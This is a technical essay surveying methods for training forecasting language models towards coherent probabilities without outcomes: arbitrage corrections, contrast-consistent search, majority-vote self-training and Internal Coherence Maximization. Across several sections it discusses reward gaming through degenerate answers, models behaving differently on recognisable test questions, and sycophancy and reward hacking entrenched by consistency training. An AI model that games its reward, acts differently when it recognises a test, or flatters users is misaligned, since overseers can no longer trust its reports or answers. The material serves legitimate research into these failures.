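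A slight initial preference breaks the tie, regardless of the true probability of signing. If the model initially gives signing a 40% probability in 60% of its attempts, its answers for not signing are still evenly split, and each round of fine-tuning reproduces the filtered frequencies exactly, it will give 40% in 96% of its attempts after four rounds. If it had leaned towards 30%, it would have settled on 30% instead.

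A larger group of related questions can let a trainer identify which answer is the outlier. If a model gives about 40% to four phrasings of a question and 70% to a fifth, lowering the fifth to about 40% removes most of the conflict, but the other four answers may still share a mistake.

Pres and colleagues also describe one-sided updates, which hold one answer fixed and train the other to match it. If the trainer has reason to trust the answer to the direct question more, holding it fixed avoids making a good answer worse. Without such a reason, the choice of which answer to fix is arbitrary. Fixing the 40% for signing gives 60% for not signing, while fixing the 70% for not signing gives 30% for signing.

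### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues call the answer-correcting system from the previous section ArbitrageForecaster. Its corrected answers show what targets for training on coherent answers might look like.

The system corrects the answers for one check by finding the coherent prices that give a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those answers. It then returns the corrected price of the original question. For two phrasings of the same question, the corrected price is the average of the two answers in log-odds, so 70% and 40% become 55.5%. For a question and its negation, the system subtracts the negation's answer from 100% and then averages in the same way, which changes the treaty forecaster's answer for signing to 34.8%.

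The system can apply several checks in a row, weighting each estimate by the number of answers behind it so that the last check doesn't dominate. If a paraphrase of the treaty question then gets 50%, the 34.8% counts twice and the 50% once, which gives 39.7%. Equal weights would have given 42.2%.

The corrected forecasts can still conflict. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, its paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The system corrects the first answer to about 55% using the second, and the second to about 65% using the third. To reduce the remaining gap, Paleka and colleagues repeatedly apply the system to its own output. They prove that the violation of the paraphrase check shrinks to zero if the corrections settle on probabilities strictly between 0% and 100% and the system always writes the same related questions for a given question.

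The cost rises steeply with repetition. With all ten checks, one forecast takes 49 model calls, and r levels of repetition take 49^r. Using GPT-4o-mini, Paleka and colleagues estimated about $0.02 per question at one level and $2,500 at four, so they tested only a few checks. A trainer who used the corrected answers as targets would bear this cost during training, but the trained model could then answer in a single call.

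The table gives the results on news questions. Each corrected column shows four levels of repetition, except for ExpEvidence (the law of total probability), where the system applied the check four times in a row with new related questions. The rows for checks give the average violation, measured by the arbitrage metric. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and Paraphrase | ExpEvidence |
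|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

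Correcting for negation cut violations of the negation check to about a ninth of their original level, but it doubled violations of Cond and But and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for paraphrase improved the Brier score slightly. ExpEvidence did best, with lower violations on all ten checks and a better Brier score, although Paleka and colleagues didn't consider this clear evidence that it helps consistently. Averaging several answers also tends to pull extreme forecasts towards the middle, which would improve an overconfident model's score without adding information about the events.

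The dominance theorem guarantees a better total score over a question and its negation, but the table scores only the original question, so the worse Brier score after the negation correction doesn't contradict the theorem. If the model handles negated questions badly, averaging the two answers improves the forecasts on the negations and harms the forecasts on the originals. That would be an example of the credit problem, since the system weights both answers equally and has no way to identify the more accurate one. Training on these targets would then teach the model the worse forecasts for the original questions.

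### Self-training in an artificial language

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested whether a model can become coherent by training on its own text. They trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, R and S, which work like "less than" and "greater than". Each sentence relates two named objects by R or S. The rules of ordering connect the sentences; for example, if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c.

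The researchers measured each belief by hiding the relation between two names and reading the probability that the model gave to R. They checked these probabilities against the rules of logic and probability. They also calculated the average entropy of the beliefs. A belief with probability p has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a belief of 50%, 0.88 for 70% and 0 for certainty.

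After the initial training, Betz and Richardson's models had incoherent beliefs, even though the training texts were consistent. The models then generated texts expressing their current beliefs and trained on those. Their beliefs gradually became more coherent and more consistent with the rules of ordering. Betz and Richardson used violations to measure this improvement, not to penalize the models.

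An earlier study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, offers an explanation for the initial conflicts. It found that a model's belief in a sentence follows the share of training texts that support it. If three texts order three objects as a < b < c, b < c < a and c < a < b, then two of the three texts support each of "a < b", "b < c" and "c < a", but the three sentences can't all be true. Beliefs of 67% in each are coherent as probabilities, and the contradiction appears only when a model treats everything above 50% as true. In the study, more diverse training texts led to more inconsistency.

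In that study, self-training made the models more coherent and also more informative, meaning more confident, so they weren't resolving conflicts by giving up their beliefs. The study measured informativeness by entropy, which is zero for a model that is certain of any ordering, true or false. The models with the most inconsistent beliefs improved the most and ended up furthest from their original beliefs. Neither entropy nor the coherence measures compare the new beliefs with a true ordering, so these experiments don't show that self-training makes beliefs accurate.

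### Shortcuts

If a trainer asks related questions in the same session, the model can earn the reward very easily by answering the first with any number and calculating the rest. For example, it can give signing 40%, then subtract that from 100% to give not signing 60%. GPT-OSS-120B could already do this when Andrews and Sarkar put all the questions in one query, so the reward would teach such a model almost nothing. Asking the questions in separate sessions prevents the model from using its earlier answers.

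Considering related possibilities together can still improve the forecast itself. Lee and colleagues describe a system that won a forecasting competition on the platform Metaculus partly by doing this. When asked whether the first quarter of negative growth would come in the fall, it also considered winter and summer. The competition, however, scored its answers against outcomes.

A model can recognise the test even when questions are asked in separate sessions, because generated questions have a distinctive style, such as "Will both of the following occur?" followed by a list. It could learn to answer these one way and ordinary questions another, so that violations disappeared in training but persisted in ordinary use. Paleka and colleagues wrote their combined questions in the same format as ordinary ones, partly because they worried that an unnatural format would change how models behave.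 Andrews recommends describing each formal problem in several ways and penalising conflicts between the answers.

Coherence depends heavily on the prompt. Answers became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a summary of how often past returns had fallen into each range, but much less coherent when they instead told the model to count those frequencies itself and use them as a starting point. A trainer should therefore measure progress with prompts and checks not used in training.

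The most harmful shortcut comes from errors in the questions. Suppose the generator writes "Will the treaty be signed after 2040?" as the negation of "Will the treaty be signed by 2040?", even though the treaty may never be signed. A good forecaster might give 40% to signing by 2040, 20% to signing later and 40% to never. The first two add up to 60%, so the penalty raises each by 20 points, to 60% and 40%. This teaches the model that the treaty is certain to be signed eventually. If the generator makes this mistake regularly, the model will learn to treat any event in a deadline question as certain to happen eventually.

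A few faulty groups can have a large influence because they tend to produce large violations. Suppose 5% of the pairs are faulty and their forecasts miss the assumed total by 40 points, while forecasts for the rest miss the correct total by 5. Under the squared penalty, the faulty pairs supply about 30% of the overall correction. An adversary makes this worse because a false relation is an easy way to make a good forecaster look incoherent.

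Paleka and colleagues use a model call to reject faulty groups, and they include examples of such errors in its prompt. In one example for the Consequence check, half of the world's population living in Asia in 2050 supposedly implies that Asia will have at least 3 billion people. The checker should reject this, because the conclusion also depends on the world's total population. Andrews suggests defining the events formally before putting them into words, which is safer where possible because the remaining errors can come only from the wording.

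## Coherent forecasts that carry no information

Even if every question is well written and training removes every violation, the model's forecasts about the treaty may still carry no information. Every coherent forecast earns the full coherence reward, so training for coherence doesn't ensure accuracy.

### Why all coherent forecasts tie

A forecaster can choose any probability distribution over the atoms of a group of questions (the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish) and answer each question with the total probability of the atoms in which its event happens. These answers are in the coherent set by definition, so their distance from it is zero, and so is the arbitrage profit, which equals that distance. A coherence reward depends only on violations, so every distribution earns the same reward, and the true one earns no more than any false one.

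Accuracy, by contrast, depends on how far the answers are from the true probabilities. A coherence reward doesn't use the true probabilities, so answers of 40% and 60% earn the same reward whether the treaty's true chance is 5% or 95%.

Asking more related questions narrows the range of coherent answers, but it need not leave only the true ones. For an event and its negation, the coherent answers form a line inside the square of possible answers. For the 14 events in the stock experiment by Andrews and Sarkar, they form a three-dimensional set inside a 14-dimensional cube, so a forecaster that picked its answers at random would almost certainly be incoherent.

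But extra questions only rule out answers that no distribution could have produced. A distribution over complete descriptions of the world gives coherent answers to all questions about it, so a forecaster that takes every answer from one false distribution will never contradict itself. The true distribution passes the same checks, so they don't favor it over the false one. Questions about new events even give the forecaster more ways to be wrong, because they split the atoms further and the laws of probability allow any division of an atom's probability among its parts.

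### Degenerate solutions

Suppose the next round of treaty talks will take place in exactly one of four cities: Geneva, Vienna, Oslo or Doha. The true probability is 70% for Geneva and 10% for each of the others. A forecaster that knows nothing about the talks could still earn most or all of the coherence reward in several ways.

The simplest such forecaster answers 50% to every question. It passes any test made up only of questions and their negations. It also passes seven of the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues, including And, Or and the law of total probability. For example, P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q" can all have a probability of 50% if P and Q always happen together. The forecaster fails Cond, which requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of "P and Q", because 50% times 50% is 25%. It also fails CondCond and But. A trainer can rule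 out constant 50% answers by asking about P, "P and Q" and "P but not Q", since the last two probabilities must add up to the first. Partitions with more than two options also rule them out, since four cities at 50% each add up to 200%.

Giving every atom the same probability passes all of these tests. Each of the four cities gets 25%, and "Geneva or Vienna" gets 50%. This can be difficult for a model that sees one question at a time. One question might list all four cities, while another lists only "Geneva" and "somewhere else". A model that divides its probability equally among the listed options would give Geneva 25% on the first question and 50% on the second. To be coherent, it has to use the same list of atoms for every question.

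Current models often fail to add up the probabilities of options correctly. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images with a probability for each option. When the researchers merged several options into one, such as "A or B", the smallest model gave the merged option 11.5 points less on average than the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most probable member. An average of the members' probabilities predicted the probability the model gave the merged option better than their sum did.

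A forecaster can also be certain of one arbitrary world and answer every question with 0% or 100%. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%, which is coherent whatever events the trainer asks about. Certainty also makes conditional questions easier. If the forecaster gives a 0% chance that the talks will be in Geneva, any answer to "if the talks are in Geneva, will they succeed?" passes the Cond check, because multiplying it by zero gives zero. A world in which nothing changes is a convenient choice, since a model can often tell from the question alone whether an event would be a change. Dragonevskiy found that a model with 7 billion parameters had almost no measured incoherence but was almost completely certain about most items, and he attributes part of its coherence to "confident degeneration".

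Another forecaster might use the locations of past talks but ignore all news about the next round. If 40% of past rounds were in Geneva, 30% in Vienna, 20% in Oslo and 10% in Doha, it would forecast those percentages every time. These forecasts are uninformative but coherent, and if the frequencies stay the same they are also calibrated, so a calibration test wouldn't expose the problem either.

The hardest case to detect is a detailed but false picture of the world, such as what most people believe. This forecaster follows the news and gives specific answers. Suppose the public expects the talks to be in Vienna because of an announcement that the organisers have privately abandoned. The forecaster then gives Vienna 70% and the other cities 10% each. It can pass the checks even when people disagree, because, as Dragonevskiy notes, an average of coherent opinions is still coherent for unconditional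 events. (The average can break the rules for conditional probabilities.)

AI safety researchers have studied this last case as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it holds internally. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a distinction, introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2021, between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Both give the same answers wherever people are right, so even correct feedback on those questions doesn't separate them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents isn't guaranteed to produce an honest one, even if the trainer always evaluates the answers correctly. A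 coherence reward provides much less information than correct evaluations do.

### What the ties cost in accuracy

The table compares these forecasters on the four cities. The score is the expected sum of the four squared errors, so lower is better. The informed forecaster's score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.48, which comes entirely from the uncertainty in the event. Every other forecaster's score is 0.48 plus the squared distance of its answers from the true probabilities.

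| Forecaster | Geneva | Vienna | Oslo | Doha | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier score, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Informed, but 2 points too high on each | 72% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Base rates | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% for everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
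| False picture | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.20 |
| Certain of Vienna | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.80 |

Five of the seven forecasters have zero violation, although their scores range from 0.48 to 1.80. Asking about all 14 events that the four cities can form, such as "Geneva or Oslo", wouldn't distinguish between these five if they answered by adding the cities' probabilities.

A coherence reward can also rank a less accurate forecaster above a more accurate one. The forecaster that is 2 points too high on every city is almost as accurate as the informed one, with a score of 0.4816 before rounding, but earns less reward than the forecaster that is certain of Vienna. Comparing forecasters by reward is therefore misleading unless they have similar knowledge.

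### Which solution training reaches

Training can avoid a degenerate solution despite the ties. If gradient descent could adjust each answer separately, a penalty on the squared distance to the coherent set would move the answers straight to the nearest coherent list and stop there. A model that started with 75% for Geneva and 15% for each other city would end with the true probabilities.

Real training changes parameters that affect many answers at once, so it can produce different forecasts than adjusting each answer separately would. Suppose a model gives signing 40% and not signing 70%, and training can change only one number, s, which multiplies the model's internal scores before a logistic function turns them into probabilities. The original answers correspond to s = 1. At s = 0, both answers are 50%. As s grows very large, they approach 0% and 100%. These are the only two ways to make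 the answers add up to 100% without reversing which one is higher.

Gradient descent on the squared violation lowers s until both answers are 50%. If the model starts at s = 4, its answers are about 16% and 97%, and gradient descent raises s, pushing the answers towards certainty. A real model has far more parameters and could find better solutions, but the example shows that the same penalty can lead to 50% answers or to certainty, depending on the starting point. Half of Dragonevskiy's training runs without an accuracy term ended in uninformative answers.

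Random variation in a model's answers can give uninformative forecasters an advantage. Suppose a model gives signing a probability of 30% or 50%, and not signing 50% or 70%, with each answer equally likely and chosen independently. Its average answers, 40% and 60%, are coherent. But half of the pairs miss the required total of 100% by 20 points, so the average squared violation is 0.02. A model that always answers 50% has no violation and earns a higher reward, even if the true chance of signing is 40%.

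If two answers vary independently, their average squared violation equals the squared violation of their averages plus the variances of both answers. Training therefore favors answers that the forecaster can reproduce on every attempt from the wording of the question over answers that depend on finding the right evidence. The trainer can reduce this effect by averaging the answers from several attempts at each question before calculating the violation.

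The form of the reward also matters, even with a good target. Noh and colleagues train a model towards a target distribution q by sampling an option from the model's own distribution p and rewarding it. If the reward is log q, the model does best by always choosing the option with the highest target probability. In our four-city example, with the true probabilities as the target, matching the target gives an average reward of −0.94, while putting all the probability on Geneva gives −0.36. In the researchers' pilot runs with this reward, the model made merged options far too probable. Merged options that didn't include the correct answer got 3.7 to 5.2 times the total probability of their members.

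They therefore use the reward log q − log p, which is lower for options that the model already makes too probable. The average reward reaches its maximum, zero, only when p equals q. A model that is certain of Geneva still gets −0.36, which is now worse than the zero it would get for matching the target. When Noh and colleagues optimised the same targets exactly, without sampling, they got the same level of coherence violation, so the improvement in coherence came from the targets.

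### Does staying close to the starting model help?

Pres and colleagues warn that a model could trivially avoid contradictions by becoming overly conservative. Their remedy is to keep the model close to its starting version, which discourages it from replacing informed answers with 50% but also preserves its errors. The table shows two starting models with the same violation and the result of moving each to the nearest coherent answers.

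| Starting model | Geneva, Vienna, Oslo, Doha at the start | After the correction | Expected Brier score, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 75%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| Mostly wrong | 15%, 75%, 15%, 15% | 10%, 70%, 10%, 10% | 1.21 → 1.20 |

Both models improve by 0.01, so the gap between them stays at 0.72. Staying close to the starting model is a good idea if that model's forecasts are already informative, but the coherence violations don't show whether they are.

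*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence more broadly, as how well a whole set of behaviours fits together according to a pretrained model. The model's own probabilities again determine which set is best. If the model has absorbed a popular misconception, a set of answers built around it may fit together very well.

Training a model on its own answers can also strengthen its errors. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have particular faults. One was sycophancy, in which a model confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The researchers then applied seven methods that train a model to be consistent across samples, prompts or answer formats. Sycophancy increased more often than it decreased, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Reward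 hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, usually became rarer, and two of the methods reduced it in 80% of runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress faults that appear only under some conditions and to amplify stable ones. However, they found that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, without selecting the consistent ones, accounted for much of the suppression. Their experiments tested behaviour, not probabilities, and most of the methods reward agreement, as majority-vote training does, but a forecaster's errors could follow the same pattern. A mistake that depends on a question's wording creates coherence violations, while a popular misconception that shapes every answer may create none.

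A trainer can reduce this dependence on the starting model by adding known answers. Noh and colleagues train toward a target that gives the original model's answer a weight of 70% and the correct answer 30%, and they apply the same target to every way of grouping the options. On their smallest model, this cut the average distance between the answers to regrouped and original questions from 14.8 to 5.8 points and raised accuracy from 60.8% to 67.1%. Using only the original model's answers as the target would have made those answers coherent, whether or not they were correct.

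### Contrast-consistent search

A more optimistic view is that a model needs some shared source to keep its answers consistent across thousands of separate questions, even if those answers are false, and its knowledge of the world is an obvious one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to use this idea with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which they introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They argued that few features inside a language model other than truth would satisfy the rules of consistency.

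CCS reads answers from a model's internal activations and not from its text. For each question, the researchers wrote one version with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They ran both through the model and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the method wouldn't simply detect which word came last. Finally, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The probe minimises

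loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The part before the plus sign between the brackets is the squared violation of the negation rule. Burns and colleagues saw that a probe could bring this part to zero by always answering 50%, so they added the confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Negation term | Confidence term | Loss |
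|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which answer means "true". Burns and colleagues tested both labellings and reported the more accurate one, though they also describe a way to use conjunctions to choose a labelling without known answers.

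The confidence term makes sense for settled facts, such as whether cats are mammals, but it would be harmful for forecasts. A forecaster that correctly gives an uncertain event 70% has a loss of 0.09, while one that is certain of the wrong outcome has a loss of zero. The term stops a forecaster from minimizing the loss by answering 50% to every question, but the forecaster can still minimize it by being certain of an arbitrary set of consistent outcomes.

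CCS worked fairly well at first. Across five models and ten sets of questions, its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' ordinary outputs, adjusted to favour both answers equally. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with a series of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model's ordinary outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model stayed above 82%.

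Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that these results didn't come from any special link between consistency and truth. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can assign p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem, which uses a version of the loss that treats yes and no symmetrically, covers probes that aren't certain. Given any probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is a probe that has the same loss as the first and produces that classification. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p on the questions whose classification should change gives this probe.

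These theorems show that bad solutions exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Many of the CCS probes detected which word had been added with 100% accuracy, while accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The solution a probe found depended on its random starting values. In another experiment, the prompts stated what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

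The researchers tried a subtler version in which the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question and only showed that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's answers about companies, although they did well on other topics. This result resembles the false picture in our list of degenerate solutions, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't know whether their probes tracked Alice's beliefs. In the experiment with stated opinions, for example, a probe could just be detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

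The consistency rule may not have contributed much even when CCS worked. A standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using consistency, made similar predictions. The paper cites Emmons's calculation that this method was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Both methods seem to find the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is sometimes that one is true and the other false.

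Later work tried to remove the distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, because the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method that works well only for concepts already prominent in the pretrained model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than random guessing.

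*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that all the prompting and probing methods it studied were vulnerable to prominent features other than truth. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency rules won't solve it either, because a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can be consistent too. A forecaster that had learned one of these sets of beliefs could pass every consistency check on questions about 2050, and without outcomes the trainer couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

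## Agreement as the only reward on questions that can be checked

On maths problems, researchers can check whether a model has settled on the right answer or a common mistake, which they can't yet do for questions about 2050. They hide the answers from the training algorithm, reward the model only for agreeing with itself, and then use the answers to measure how much its accuracy changed.

### Agreement and coherence

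An agreement reward compares several answers to the same question, while a coherence reward compares answers to different but related questions. If a model answers "Will the treaty be signed by 2040?" five times and says yes three times, an agreement reward goes to the three yes answers. A coherence reward would also need the model's answer to a second question, such as whether the treaty will still be unsigned in 2040. Pres and colleagues call the first rule an invariance because rewording the question should not change the answer. They call the second an equivariance because changing the question should change the answer to match, so negating a question should turn 40% into 60%.

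Like a coherence reward, an agreement reward can't penalise a mistake that the model makes every time. Experiments with agreement can therefore show how much a model can improve using only what it has already learned, and what happens when training goes on for too long. The size of the gains may not carry over to forecasting, because a good forecast depends on facts about the world, while the answer to a maths problem follows from the problem itself.

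### Majority-vote training

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. The trainer keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
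4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model votes again in the next round.

The table shows the average accuracy of a single attempt before and after training. AIME and AMC are American maths competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
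|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains on AIME are surprising because the 7-billion-parameter maths model's first votes gave the right label for only 37% of the problems. Yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how widely the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose 17% of attempts give the most popular wrong answer, 13% give the right one, and the other 70% give many different wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong label, but those 70% still correctly receive a reward of zero.

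A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the vote picks it, every wrong attempt earns a 1 and every right attempt earns a 0. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong answers for attempts to be split among, which may be one reason the gains on GPQA were small. Another possible reason is that voting can't supply a scientific fact the model never learned.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and trained the smallest model on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and almost as many of the hardest, 22.3%. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words), with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them with an average of 624 tokens. The model could probably do much of this mathematics from the start, but its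 solutions were often too long or didn't end with a readable answer.

### What voting amplifies

If a model has a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly on each independent attempt, the majority of three attempts is right with a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. The first term is the probability that all three attempts are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. More attempts raise the total further, but if each attempt instead has a 60% chance of being wrong, they make the majority more likely to be wrong.

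| Attempts | Majority right if each attempt is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each attempt is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority votes. The first is that a sample of votes may miss the answer the model is most likely to give, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The second is that the model's most likely answer may be wrong. More attempts don't reduce this error, and in general no one can identify it without outside information. The paper's training method makes more cautious updates when the vote is split, which limits the damage from chance errors but doesn't help when the model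 is confidently wrong.

Training on the votes then strengthens the leaning. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one round would move the model if the trainer ran it to completion. If p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, the new share is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the round. With β = 1, a share of 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Real training covers only part of this distance in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and its share keeps growing.

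This process can raise average accuracy a lot without changing the model's most common answer to any question. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of its attempts on 70% of the questions. On the rest, it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts and the right answer in 40%. Its average accuracy is 54%. Once training makes it give its most common answer every time, its accuracy is 70%. If its most common answer had been right on only 45% of the questions, its accuracy would have fallen from 49% to 45%.

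The same change can make a forecaster worse even when its accuracy rises. If we treat the share of yes answers as the model's probability, its average Brier score before training in the first example is 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. After training, the model is certain about everything and wrong on 30% of the questions, so its score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding the distribution of the model's answers, which may be the most useful thing the model has for forecasting.

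### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for longer and on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. With 12,000 training problems from MATH or 919 from older AIME competitions, the model's accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level, matching the peak from training on the true answers.

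On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is doing the equivalent. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when the researchers trained for more than two passes through the data.

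He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by tuning four training settings for majority voting and for each of four rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Models rewarded for the probability of the whole text wrote very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Models rewarded for low average uncertainty per word repeated themselves.

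In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while models trained on 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model soon gives a steady answer to each one and has no more reward to gain, whereas with a constant supply of new problems, giving the same answer to all of them becomes the easier way to earn the reward. This is a problem for training on generated forecasting questions, since a main reason to use them is their unlimited supply. A varied set of coherence checks would rule out a constant answer, though not every other degenerate solution.

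Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by testing the model on 1% of the problems with known answers.
- They took the votes once, from the starting model, and kept those labels fixed. A constant answer then no longer matches the labels, and the model did about as well as with updated votes.
- They trained only on the third of the problems with the largest majorities, which took no known answers to select.

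A trainer with only long-range questions can't use the first remedy but can still use the other two. Both rely on the starting model's answers. Fixed labels preserve its mistakes, and selecting large majorities helps only if the model is usually right when its attempts agree.

How long a model can train before collapsing depends heavily on what it had learned beforehand. In He and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model with further training on reasoning stayed stable. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) likewise found that success depends on the base model's reasoning ability.

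### Internal Coherence Maximization

Majority voting treats each question separately. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together across thousands of examples. It scores a set of labels by

score = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictory pairs

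The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the pretrained model assigns to each label yᵢ, given example xᵢ and all the other labelled examples. The last term counts violations of simple logical rules, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims. The first two are that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the reverse. The other two compare writing correct code with cheating on software tests in the same way. Logical consistency requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are the more harmless options, because the pretrained model gives each of these labels a higher probability given the other. Reversing every label would be just as consistent, but the model gives the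 reversed labelling a lower probability. Contrast-consistent search had no such way to tell a labelling from its reverse.
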